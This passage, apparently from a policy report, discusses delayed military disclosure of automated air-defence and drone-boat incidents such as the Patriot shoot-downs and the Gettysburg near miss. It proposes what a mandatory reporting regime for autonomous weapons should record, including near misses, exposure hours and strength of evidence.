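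Armed forces decide what to disclose and when. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. After the *Gettysburg* accident, Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet the ship had destroyed. According to Janes, the Navy released its investigation, which also covers the near miss, almost a year later, on 4 December 2025.

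Public databases cannot fix this because they depend on the same disclosures. The AI Incident Database lists only one press report for the capsized boat. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), calls the boat accidents "AI-related malfunctions", although the Navy had left open whether a person sent the command. Anyone who counted such entries as AI failures would be treating a guess about the cause as a finding.

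### What a reporting duty would have to record

Civilian crash reports already lack the miles driven without a crash, so copying them would not be enough. A duty for weapons would have to cover:

- **Exposure:** hours in each firing mode, objects classified, and friendly traffic within range.
- **Near misses:** every friendly object that the weapon labelled hostile, whether or not anyone fired, and who or what prevented the shot.
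- **Recent changes:** new software, but also new procedures, rules of engagement, locations and neighbouring units. A report limited to software would have missed the standby order of 2003.
- **The crew's view:** what each operator saw and heard, and how many seconds remained. The Defense Science Board found that investigators often lacked the data to pin down exact causes.
- **Known faults:** earlier tests that showed the same problem, and the official who accepted the risk.
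- **Strength of evidence:** whether each stated cause rests on recorded data, testimony or conjecture.

Allies would have to agree on a data format beforehand. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because investigators had trouble obtaining American technical data that British systems could read, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. A deadline for a first report would also help, because other crews may be using the same software and procedure in the meantime. The two Patriot shoot-downs were ten days apart by the local calendar.

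Operators will not report near misses if they expect punishment. In the F/A-18 case, an army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, though Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley attributed the recommendation to hindsight bias. The people who collect reports should therefore be separate from those who decide on discipline, and automatic logs should supply the basic facts so that the count of near misses does not depend on what crews are willing to disclose.

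Recording near misses would also make estimates of the error rate much more precise. With only two shoot-downs, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 30 times the lower end. If a register had recorded 41 independent false classifications in the same 41,000 sorties, the interval for the weapon's error rate would have been about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 740.
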